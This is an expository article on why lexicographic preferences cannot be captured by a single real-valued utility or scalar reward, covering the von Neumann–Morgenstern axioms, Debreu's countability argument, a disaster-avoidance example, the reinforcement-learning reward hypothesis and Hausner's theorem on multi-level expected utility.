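# Why some preferences cannot be represented by a single scalar reward, and the lexicographic utility alternative

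## What does it mean to represent preferences by a number?

A utility function assigns a real number to each of an agent's options, with larger numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe what an agent wants. Computer scientists do much the same in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in all these fields usually assume that one number per option is enough.

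An agent may put one aim strictly above another, so that no gain in the lesser aim makes up for any loss in the greater. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that lists of numbers, compared in dictionary order, can describe preferences over risky options that no single number can describe.

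### Preferences and order

Decision theory starts with comparisons and introduces numbers later. An agent's preference relation, written ≿, records how the agent compares any two options, where X ≿ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y. If X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y.

A preference relation is complete if, for any two options X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. An investor who can rank any two portfolios has complete preferences over portfolios. Completeness is less obvious when the options are very different in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to the age of sixty. Being indifferent between them would count as ranking them, but having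 no view would not. Some economists avoid the difficulty by identifying preference with choice, since an agent who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which makes completeness a substantive assumption.

Transitivity means that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. For example, someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, must like tea at least as much as cocoa. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent considers Y at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, yet strictly prefers X to Z. If it holds X, it is willing to swap X for Y and then Y for Z. Because it strictly prefers X to Z, it will also pay some small sum to swap Z for X. It now has X again but less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

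A utility function u represents a preference relation if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y. When there are finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Numbering the options from worst to best, with tied options sharing a number, gives one. Over a continuum of options, some complete and transitive preferences, such as lexicographic ones, have no utility function.

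Utilities obtained in this way represent only the order of the options. If 0, 1 and 2 represent a ranking of three outcomes, then so do 0, 1 and 500. The gaps between the numbers are arbitrary, but averages depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with four outcomes whose utilities are 0, 2, 4 and 5. A fair coin toss between the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and a fair coin toss between those numbered 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first toss looks better. If the best outcome is relabelled from 5 to 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and looks better. Ranking risky options by averaging therefore requires numbers that represent more than order, which a ranking of the outcomes alone can't provide.

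### Lotteries and the four axioms

The numbers that represent preferences come from preferences over risky options, called lotteries. A lottery assigns each outcome a nonnegative probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A certain outcome is a lottery that assigns it probability one. If L and M are lotteries and p is a probability, then the mixture pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that plays L with probability p and M otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) works through an example with three outcomes. Suppose L gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and M gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Mixing 60% of L with 40% of M gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives the other two 0.3 and 0.2. The result is also a lottery, so an agent with preferences over all lotteries has preferences over all mixtures of them.

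In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked which preferences over lotteries amount to ranking them by an average. Their answer uses four axioms: completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, plus independence and continuity.

Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. In symbols, for all lotteries L, M and N and every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Two coins have the same chance of landing heads. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. An agent who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

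The independence axiom needs its "if and only if". Suppose an agent wants some chance of a prize but does not care how large the chance is. Mixing never reverses this agent's preferences, so one direction of the axiom holds. But mixing can erase a strict preference. The agent strictly prefers the prize to nothing, but when each option is mixed half and half with the prize, the options become the certain prize and a 50% chance of it, and the agent is indifferent between them. No average of utilities can rank lotteries this way, and only the two-way form of independence rules it out.

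Real people violate independence, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a random draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a draw in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500 than one in which 34 pay $2,400. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing under both. By independence, a change common to both options should not affect which one people prefer. Lexicographic preferences, by contrast, can satisfy independence in full.

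Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, requires that if L ≿ M ≿ N, then there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. That is, some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam (destinations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under continuity, the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with some chance of Cardiff, say three quarters, and Amsterdam otherwise.

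The extra information comes from that break-even chance. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the gamble's expected utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. Bangkok is exactly as good as the gamble, so its utility is also ¾. If the break-even chance had been one in a hundred, Bangkok's utility would have been 0.01, and we would say that the traveller finds it barely better than Amsterdam.

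The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that this always works. Take a finite set of outcomes and a preference relation over all lotteries on them. The relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L), the expected utility of L, is the sum p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … over the outcomes x₁, x₂, … that L yields with probabilities p₁, p₂, …. A utility function of this sort, whose value for a lottery is the expected value of the utilities of its outcomes, is a linear utility. The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything. It says that the agent's preferences are the same as those of someone who does. It also runs in both directions, so that anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of a real-valued function satisfies all four axioms, continuity included, whether or not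 they have ever thought about them.

A linear utility is unique up to positive affine transformation: if u represents the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other linear utility does. The traveller's utilities of 0, ¾ and 1 can become 1, 4 and 5 (multiply by four and add one), and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units but agree on which of two temperature differences is larger. Differences in utility therefore have a meaning in terms of preference. As Bowling and colleagues point out, saying that W is better than X by exactly as much as Y is better than Z means that the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss over W and Z and a fair coin toss over X and Y. The zero and the unit have no such meaning, so the theorem gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

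### Dictionary order and the disaster example

Lexicographic order compares two vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length by the first entry where they differ, and the vector with the larger number there ranks higher. So (3, 0) ranks above (2, 1000) because 3 is greater than 2, regardless of the second entries. The first entries of (3, 1) and (3, 0) tie, so (3, 1) ranks higher because its second entry is larger. Two vectors are equally good only if they agree in every entry.

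The running example is an agent that faces three outcomes, which it ranks from worst to best as disaster, plain and good. Option A gives a 0.1% chance of disaster and a 99.9% chance of good. Option B gives plain for certain. The agent prefers B, and would still prefer B if A's chance of disaster were one in a billion or any other positive number. It considers the chance of good only when two options have the same chance of disaster, and then it prefers the option with the higher chance of good.

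These preferences are easy to write down with two numbers per option, the probability of avoiding disaster and the probability of the good outcome. Option C, added here for comparison, has the same chance of disaster as A but gives the plain outcome where A gives the good one.

| Option | Disaster | Plain | Good | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | (0.999, 0.999) |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | (1, 0) |
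| C | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | (0.999, 0) |

In lexicographic order, B comes first because 1 is greater than 0.999, and A ranks above C on the second entry. The agent can compare any two lotteries this way, and its preferences never form a cycle. They are therefore complete and transitive, but they violate continuity.

A single number for each outcome is enough to rank the three certain outcomes, such as 0 for disaster, 1 for plain and 2 for good. But averaging those numbers gives A an expected utility of 1.998 and B an expected utility of 1, which ranks A above B when the preference is for B. This alone proves little, because the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, and other numbers in the same order would give different averages.

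The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more familiar gamble with the same structure, in which a person dies with some probability and otherwise gains $10. Many people think they would refuse it, however small the probability of death. Death corresponds to disaster, the person's present situation to plain, and being $10 richer to good.

### Rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning studies agents that act repeatedly, and its basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and of the reward, a real number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability distribution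 over actions.

The return of a run is its cumulative reward, usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards in order, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) gives two reasons for discounting in *Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it gives the agent a reason to reach its goal sooner. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the next step.

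Murphy's example is a column of five cells. The agent moves up or down one cell at a time, and the run ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0. The agent starts in the middle, and γ is 0.9. An agent that always moves down reaches the bottom in two moves, with rewards 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9. An agent that moves up once and then heads down needs four moves, and its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Without discounting (γ = 1), both would get 1. If the agent instead chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, its policy doesn't determine which run will happen. Half of its runs end at the top and half at the bottom, so its expected return without discounting is 0.5. The standard aim in reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

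In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is now known as the reward hypothesis. He claimed, in the wording that Bowling and colleagues quote, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single real number, as opposed to a vector. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, held that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues observe that the two claims together imply that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. However, phrases like "goals and purposes" and "well thought of" are loose, so the hypothesis needs a formal reading before anyone can prove or refute it.

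A policy in an MDP produces a probability distribution over runs, which is a lottery whose outcomes are runs. Each run's return is a single real number, and the policy's expected return is the expected value of that number, so expected return is a linear utility. Any goal that amounts to maximising expected return must therefore satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the agent in the disaster example violates one of them.

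## Why can no real-valued function reproduce a lexicographic preference?

The preferences in the disaster example are complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers to the lotteries reproduces them. This follows from a fact about the real numbers that the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. His paper, published in the collection *Decision Processes*, used an example without risk.

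### Pairs of real numbers

Suppose the options are all pairs of real numbers (x, y), such as amounts of two goods. The agent wants as much as possible of the first good and considers the second only to break ties. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) describes how a company could choose this way. The top executive decides between any two options, and if she is indifferent, she passes the decision to her deputy. If her utility function is x and her deputy's is y, the company's preferences are lexicographic, even though each of them has a real-valued utility function.

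Suppose a real-valued function u represents these preferences. For any real number x, the agent prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between these two utilities form an interval of positive length, I(x). If x′ is greater than x, the agent prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so I(x′) lies entirely above I(x). The intervals for different values of x therefore do not overlap.

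Every interval of positive length contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. We can therefore pick a rational from each I(x), and since the intervals don't overlap, different values of x get different rationals. The rationals are countable, which means that a single list (first, second, third and so on) can include all of them. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can include all the real numbers. There are therefore too few rationals to give each x its own, so the function u does not exist. Cantor was also the first to consider lexicographic orders with finitely many entries, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lexicographic order*.

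The function 1000x + y fails because it gives (0, 1500) a larger number than (1, 0), and any other fixed weight on x fails in the same way. Squeezing all values of y into a narrow band, so that the second good never adds more than, say, 0.01 to the utility, works only for values of x that are at least 0.01 apart. Each x needs its own range of utilities for the different values of y, but on the real line there is no next value of x to mark where that range could end.

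A function can assign every pair of real numbers its own real number, so the number of points in the plane is not the obstacle. Interleaving decimal digits does this, for instance, turning (0.50, 0.90) into 0.5900 and (0.51, 0.00) into 0.5010. But the first pair gets the larger number, while the lexicographic agent prefers the second. Interleaving instead represents a preference that compares the first digit of x, then the first digit of y, then the second digit of x, and so on. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) constructs a class of preferences like this, which have utility functions even though they rank every two distinct points strictly.

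Lexicographic preferences are not especially complicated. An agent with lexicographic preferences over lists of n numbers needs only n simple criteria, one for each entry. Mandler therefore argues that the existence of a utility function is a poor test of whether a preference has a concise description, though economists have traditionally treated it as a sign of one.

The proof also relies on utilities being real numbers. Rizza studies utility functions with values in other ordered systems and finds very simple ones for the lexicographic order on the plane. For example, suppose we extend the real numbers with an infinitesimal ε, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. Then x + εy ranks pairs (x, y) correctly, because no real multiple of ε can outweigh a nonzero real difference in x.

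### The general condition

A complete and transitive preference relation has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense set of options. Mandler credits this result to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff (1948) and to Debreu (1954). A set Z is order-dense if, whenever X ≻ Y and neither X nor Y is in Z, some member of Z lies strictly between them. Here, options between which the agent is indifferent count as a single option.

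Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives a full proof but regrets that the condition lacks "a simple, intuitive interpretation". One way to understand it is through yes-or-no questions. Asking "is it at least r?" for every rational r is enough to tell any two different real numbers apart, and there are only countably many rationals. So if an agent has a utility function, countably many questions about utility can separate any two options that the agent doesn't consider equally good.

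Conversely, countably many questions are enough to build a utility function, provided that a yes for one option means a yes for every better option. An option gets ½ point for a yes to the first question, ¼ for the second, ⅛ for the third, and so on. A better option never gets fewer points, and it gets more if at least one question separates the two. The total is therefore a utility function.

A countable order-dense set provides such questions. For each member z, the two questions are whether an option is at least as good as z and whether it is strictly better than z. If X ≻ Y, then X or Y is in the set, or some member lies between them. In each case, one of the questions separates X from Y.

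For the other direction, we start from a utility function and consider the intervals with rational endpoints, of which there are countably many. From each interval that contains the utility of some option, we select one such option. Between any two options with different utilities there is then a selected option, unless no option's utility falls in the gap between theirs. These gaps don't overlap, so there are only countably many, and we can add an option at each end of every gap while keeping the set countable.

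In the lexicographic plane, if a question separates (x, 1) from (x, 0), its answer is yes for every pair whose first entry is larger than x and no for every pair whose first entry is smaller. The same question therefore can't separate (y, 1) from (y, 0) for any other number y, so every real number would need its own question.

The same failure can occur with a single good. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, breaking ties in favour of the positive number. Then 0.5 ranks just above −0.5, and both rank above 0.4 and −0.4. Every distance between 0 and 1 has its own ranked pair, so no utility function exists. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) cites a finance textbook in which Eugene Fama and Merton Miller wrote that completeness (which they call comparability) and transitivity guarantee a utility function over bundles of any number of goods.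 Varma points out that this is false even for one good.

### Countable sets of options

Complete and transitive preferences over countably many options, including lexicographic ones, always have a utility function. Fishburn's proof lists the options and assigns them numbers one at a time. The first option gets 0. If the option in position n is better than all the earlier ones, it gets n, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets −n. If it ties with an earlier option, it gets the same number. Otherwise, it gets a rational number between those of the closest earlier options on either side. Such a number always exists because only finitely many options have numbers at each step, and there is a rational number between any two different numbers.

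For pairs of whole numbers (m, n), starting from zero, there is a simple formula:

u(m, n) = m + n/(n + 1).

The fraction n/(n + 1) increases with n but never reaches 1, so u(0, 0) is 0, u(0, 1) is ½, u(0, 1000) is about 0.999, and u(1, 0) is 1. No amount of the second good makes up for one unit of the first, yet u represents the preference with a single number.

The formula still works if the second entry is any nonnegative real number, even though the set of pairs is then uncountable. Only the first entry has to be a whole number, because the formula fits every value of the second entry into the gap of length 1 between consecutive whole numbers.

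It is harder to find a formula when the first entry is a fraction between 0 and 1 and the second is a whole number. Fishburn sets this as an exercise, and here is one solution. If a/b is a fraction in lowest terms, reserve an interval of length 1/b³ for it. There are at most b + 1 fractions with denominator b, so together they take up at most (b + 1)/b³, which is no more than 2/b². The sum of 2/b² over all whole numbers b is finite, so all the intervals fit on the line. Now let S(a/b) be the total length reserved for fractions smaller than a/b, and define

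u(a/b, n) = S(a/b) + (1/b³) × n/(n + 1).

Each fraction then has its own interval, in the right order, with room for every value of n. The same method can't work for all real numbers between 0 and 1, because uncountably many positive lengths never have a finite sum.

Restricting the alternatives to a countable set avoids Debreu's result, but it does not help an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility. Roberts (1970), in *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?*, notes that ranking the alternatives and finding a utility function are equivalent when the number of alternatives is finite, "as it is in all practical examples", but leaves lotteries out of the discussion.

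### The disaster example and continuity

Continuity requires a probability p at which the agent in the disaster example is indifferent between the plain outcome and a gamble that gives the good outcome with probability p and disaster otherwise. If p is less than 1, the gamble carries some chance of disaster, so the agent prefers the plain outcome. If p equals 1, the gamble always gives the good outcome, so the agent prefers the gamble. No value of p makes the agent indifferent, so its preferences violate continuity.

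As p rises towards 1, the gamble improves but stays worse than plain for every p below 1. The agent refuses it even at p = 0.999999. At p = 1 the gamble becomes better than plain, so the agent is never indifferent between the two.

Fishburn states the axiom in a slightly different form, which is equivalent given the other three axioms. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is strictly better than M and another is strictly worse, where both mixtures give L and N positive probability. His example is a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble on n flips of a new penny. The gamble pays $2 unless every flip lands heads, in which case the person is executed. Someone who prefers the certain dollar for every n violates the axiom. With 100 flips, only one of more than 10³⁰ possible sequences leads to execution. Fishburn thinks many people would accept the gamble if n were large enough.

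### Three outcomes are enough

The lotteries in the disaster example have the same structure as Debreu's pairs. For each number d strictly between 0 and 1, the lotteries P(d) and G(d) both give disaster with probability d. Otherwise, P(d) gives plain and G(d) gives good. The agent prefers G(d) to P(d), because the chance of disaster is the same and the chance of good is higher. But it prefers P(d) to G(e) whenever e is greater than d. For instance, it prefers a 20% chance of disaster with plain otherwise to a 21% chance of disaster with good otherwise.

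Suppose a real-valued function u represented these preferences. Then for each real number d between 0 and 1, the numbers between u(P(d)) and u(G(d)) would form an interval, and no two of these intervals would overlap. Each interval would contain a rational number that the others don't, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational numbers. So no utility function represents these preferences over lotteries with these three outcomes. The argument needs only two lotteries for each d. Knoblauch gives an equivalent example using lexicographically ordered pairs, where the first entry is any real number above 0 and up to 1 and the second is 0 or 1.

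With only two outcomes, a real-valued function can always represent the agent's preferences if they satisfy independence. Suppose the agent prefers good to bad, and let X(p) be the lottery that gives good with probability p and bad otherwise. By independence, mixing good and bad each with bad in the same proportion preserves the preference, so X(p) is better than bad for any positive p. For any smaller probability q, the lottery X(q) is a mixture of X(p) and bad, with weight q/p on X(p). Independence then implies that X(p) is better than X(q), because X(p) is better than bad. So a higher chance of good is always better, and p is a linear utility. If the agent is indifferent between the two outcomes, independence makes it indifferent between all the lotteries, and a constant function represents its preferences.

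Without independence, preferences over lotteries may have no utility function even when there are only two outcomes. Fishburn gives an example in which the agent ranks lotteries according to the probability they give one of the outcomes. Its least preferred lotteries are those whose probability is a rational number below ½, and its most preferred are those whose probability is a rational number of ½ or more. It is indifferent within each of these groups. The lotteries with irrational probabilities fall between the two groups and are ranked by their distance from ½, with ties going to the larger probability. Each irrational probability below ½ therefore forms a ranked pair with the one equally far above ½. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity in Fishburn's form, but there are uncountably many such pairs, so no utility function can represent them.

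### Failing to order and failing to average

No real-valued function can rank the lotteries of the disaster example correctly when probabilities can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, but one can if all probabilities are rational. Suppose each lottery is a draw from a finite number of equally likely tickets. There are only countably many such lotteries over three outcomes, so by the result for countable sets, some real-valued function ranks them exactly as the agent does.

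The formula for fractions can be adapted to give one. If the chance of disaster is a/b in lowest terms and the chance of good is g, let T(a/b) be the total length reserved for fractions larger than a/b. Then

U = T(a/b) + g/b³

represents the agent's preferences. A lower chance of disaster always gives a larger number, and g only matters between lotteries with the same chance of disaster.

However, neither U nor any other function that represents these preferences is an expected utility. Suppose there were a linear utility. Because its zero and unit are arbitrary, we can set the utility of plain at 0 and that of good at 1. The utility of disaster is then some negative number −L. Consider a lottery that gives disaster with probability d and good otherwise. Its expected utility is

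(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−L) = 1 − d(1 + L).

This is greater than 0, the utility of plain, whenever d is less than 1/(1 + L). An agent that maximises expected utility therefore chooses the lottery over plain if the chance of disaster is below that threshold.

If L is 999, the threshold is one in a thousand. Option A in the original example has exactly that chance of disaster, so an agent with this penalty is indifferent between A and B. If L is 999,999, the threshold is one in a million. Raising the penalty lowers the threshold but can't bring it to zero, so there is always a rational probability below it. The agent in the disaster example would refuse all of these lotteries.

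Scalar utility can therefore fail to represent a preference in two ways. Sometimes no real-valued function orders the options correctly, as with lotteries over the outcomes disaster, plain and good when probabilities can be any real numbers. In other cases, a real-valued function orders the options correctly but no expected utility function does, as when the probabilities are all rational. Only the first kind of failure requires uncountably many options.

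### No middle ground

Suppose an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. If probabilities can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, the agent has either a linear utility function or no real-valued utility function at all.

If an agent's preferences also satisfy continuity, they have a linear utility by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If they violate continuity, there are three lotteries L ≻ M ≻ N such that no mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

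Let X(p) be the mixture with probability p of L and 1 − p of N. X(p) gets strictly better as p increases, by the argument for two outcomes with L and N in place of good and bad. It is worse than M at p = 0 and better at p = 1, so there must be a switching point c such that X(p) is worse than M for every p below c and better for every p above c. The agent is not indifferent at c itself, so X(c) is either better or worse than M.

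Suppose X(c) is better than M. Mixing X(c) with any amount of N gives X(p) for some p below c, which is worse than M. Any chance of N therefore outweighs the advantage of X(c) over M, just as any chance of disaster outweighs the advantage of good over plain.

We can now construct ranked pairs as before. For each d strictly between 0 and 1, let P(d) be the mixture that gives N with probability d and M otherwise, and let G(d) be the mixture that gives N with probability d and X(c) otherwise. Independence implies that G(d) is better than P(d). It also implies that P(d) is better than G(e) whenever e is greater than d. To see why, compare P(0.2) with G(0.3). Both give N with probability at least 0.2, so we can write

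P(0.2) = 0.2 N + 0.8 M,

G(0.3) = 0.2 N + 0.8 [0.125 N + 0.875 X(c)].

The two differ only in what they give with the remaining probability of 0.8. P(0.2) gives M, and G(0.3) gives a mixture of X(c) with some N, which is worse than M. By independence, P(0.2) is better. The same calculation works for any d and e, so every real number between 0 and 1 has a ranked pair, and no real-valued utility function exists.

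If X(c) is instead worse than M, the same argument in reverse shows that any mixture of X(c) with L, however little L it contains, is better than M. L is then like a jackpot so valuable that any chance of it outweighs the difference between M and X(c). Someone who would give up any worldly good for the slightest increase in the chance of salvation has such preferences. So, given the other three axioms, every violation of continuity involves either a disaster or a jackpot of this kind.

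The argument also holds with infinitely many outcomes, as long as each lottery has only finitely many possible results. Fishburn proves the expected utility theorem in that setting. As an exercise, he asks readers to show that, given completeness, transitivity and independence, continuity holds if and only if there is a countable order-dense set of lotteries.

The result needs independence, which rules out preferences that have a utility function but no expected utility. An agent who wants some chance of a prize, however small, has such a preference. Its utility function is 1 for any lottery with a chance of the prize and 0 for any other.

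If an agent satisfies independence but no expected utility represents its preferences, then no other formula that assigns one real number to each lottery represents them either. This rules out formulas that add a term for the worst possible outcome to expected utility, or that make the penalty grow steeply as the chance of disaster approaches zero. Representing these preferences takes more than one real number per lottery, such as a vector of expected utilities compared in lexicographic order.

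## What did Hausner prove?

Hausner kept completeness, transitivity and independence and dropped continuity. He proved that an agent with such preferences still maximises expected utility, but possibly at several levels of priority, where a lower level counts only if the options tie at all higher levels.

### The theorem for finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are n outcomes, where n is at least two, and an agent has preferences over all lotteries on them. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the theorem for this case. The preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are linear utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, with k at most n − 1, such that

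L ≿ M exactly when (u₁(L), …, uₖ(L)) ≥ (u₁(M), …, uₖ(M)) in lexicographic order.

Such a list of linear utilities is called a lexicographic utility, and each entry is called a level. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, one level is enough, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

With two outcomes there is only one level, which agrees with the earlier result that independence alone gives a linear utility. With three outcomes there are at most two levels, and the disaster example needs both. With n outcomes, an agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of the second worst, and so on, needs all n − 1 levels. It doesn't need an nth because the other probabilities determine the last probability.

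It is easy to show that an agent with a lexicographic utility satisfies the three axioms. Lexicographic order is complete and transitive. For independence, let U(L) be the vector of L's expected utilities. Each entry is linear, so for any lottery N and any positive p,

U(pL + (1 − p)N) − U(pM + (1 − p)N) = p(U(L) − U(M)).

Mixing both lotteries with N therefore shrinks every difference between them by the same factor p. They still first differ at the same entry, and the difference there keeps its sign, so the preference between them doesn't change.

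The harder direction is to find the utilities when we know only that the preferences satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned lexicographic utility in their book, as Blume and colleagues note, but did not develop it. Hausner reached the result through work on vector spaces, and its mathematical core appeared in *Ordered vector spaces* (Hausner and Wendel, 1952). Two years later he applied the idea to preferences in "Multidimensional utilities", a chapter of *Decision Processes*. The next chapter, by R. M. Thrall, was about applications. Fishburn gave a more direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) and returned to the subject in a 1982 book.

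### Finding the utilities one at a time

Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that uses changes in probability. A lottery's n probabilities add up to one, so n − 1 of them determine the lottery, and we can treat it as a point in n − 1 dimensions. A change from lottery M to lottery L is an arrow from M to L. If L ≻ M, the arrow is an improvement.

Independence implies that this depends only on the arrow's direction. Suppose the arrow from M to L points the same way as the arrow from M′ to L′ and is t times as long. If we set w = 1/(1 + t), then

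wL + (1 − w)M′ = wM + (1 − w)L′.

If L ≻ M, then by independence wL + (1 − w)M′ is better than wM + (1 − w)M′. Since wL + (1 − w)M′ equals wM + (1 − w)L′, wM + (1 − w)L′ is also better than wM + (1 − w)M′, and independence then gives L′ ≻ M′. For example, if moving ten percentage points of probability from plain to good improves one lottery, then moving one percentage point from plain to good improves any other lottery.

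One improvement followed by another is also an improvement, by transitivity. No series of improvements can return the agent to the lottery it started with, because no lottery is preferred to itself. So the set of improvements contains every sum and positive multiple of its members, but not the arrow of length zero.

The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, applies to sets of this kind in a space of finitely many dimensions. It guarantees a flat surface through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with no improvements on one side and at least one strictly on the other. This surface gives the first utility, u₁. Changes along the surface leave u₁ the same, and changes towards the side with the improvements raise it, so no improvement lowers u₁.

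Whenever two lotteries differ in u₁, the agent prefers the one with the higher u₁. No improvement lowers u₁, so the agent can't prefer the other one. It can't be indifferent either, because then we could take an improvement, add any multiple of the change between the two lotteries, in either direction, and still have an improvement. A large enough multiple in the direction that lowers u₁ would make the combined change lower u₁ too, so it couldn't be an improvement.

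We still have to compare lotteries with the same u₁. The changes between them all lie in the surface, which has one dimension fewer than the original space. If none of these changes is an improvement, the agent is indifferent between such lotteries and the proof is complete. Otherwise, we apply the same theorem within the surface to get u₂, then within a smaller surface to get u₃, and so on. Each step reduces the dimension by one, so there are at most n − 1 steps.

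### The proof in the disaster example

The chance of disaster, d, and the chance of good, g, determine a lottery over disaster, plain and good. We can draw a change in the lottery as an arrow, with the change in d running horizontally and the change in g vertically. Every arrow that points even slightly left is an improvement, because it lowers the chance of disaster. An arrow that points straight up is also an improvement, because it raises the chance of good without changing the chance of disaster.

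The vertical line is the only line through the origin that has all the improvements on one side or on the line itself. Any other line has left-pointing arrows on both sides. The first utility must therefore depend on d alone and fall as d rises, so we can take u₁ = −d. The remaining changes run straight up or down, and the upward ones are improvements, so we can take u₂ = g. These formulas give the following utilities for the three certain outcomes.

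| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | −1 | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0 | 1 |

Options A, B and C now have the vectors (−0.001, 0.999), (0, 0) and (−0.001, 0), so their lexicographic order is still B, A, C. Each first entry is 1 lower than in the earlier table, which used the probability of avoiding disaster.

The same picture describes all preferences over three outcomes that satisfy the three axioms. Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, its improvements fill one side of some line. If it is indifferent to changes along the line, it has a linear utility. If it isn't, changes in one direction along the line are also improvements, and it needs a lexicographic utility with two levels.

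For an expected utility maximiser that assigns −L to disaster, 0 to plain and 1 to good, the line has slope L. If L is finite, the line is not vertical, so some arrows that slightly raise the chance of disaster count as improvements.

Blume and colleagues describe a similar example by the economist John Chipman, about an investor who wants above all to avoid ruin. One possible wealth level is negative and counts as ruin, and the others are positive. The first utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for everything else. The second is −1 for ruin and otherwise increases with wealth. The investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest probability of ruin and uses expected wealth to decide between portfolios that tie.

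Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching some target wealth. He used this to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, which Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had explained with a single utility function. According to Blume and colleagues, any preference that depends on whether some constraint is met has a lexicographic representation.

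### How much freedom is left in the numbers?

Chipman's second level assigns −1 to ruin, while the second level in the disaster example assigns 0 to disaster. We could change either number without affecting any choice. We compare two lotteries at the second level only if they have the same chance of disaster, so disaster adds the same amount to both second entries.

More generally, suppose two utilities u₁ and u₂ represent an agent's preferences lexicographically, and one level would not be enough. Then another pair represents the same preferences if and only if it has the form

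u₁′ = a·u₁ + r,

u₂′ = c·u₁ + b·u₂ + s,

where a and b are positive and c, r and s are any real numbers. The second level can thus absorb any multiple of the first, positive or negative. With more levels, each one can absorb multiples of all those above it. If we write the coefficients as a matrix, the entries on the diagonal are positive, those above it are zero and those below it can be anything. Mathematicians call such a matrix lower-triangular.

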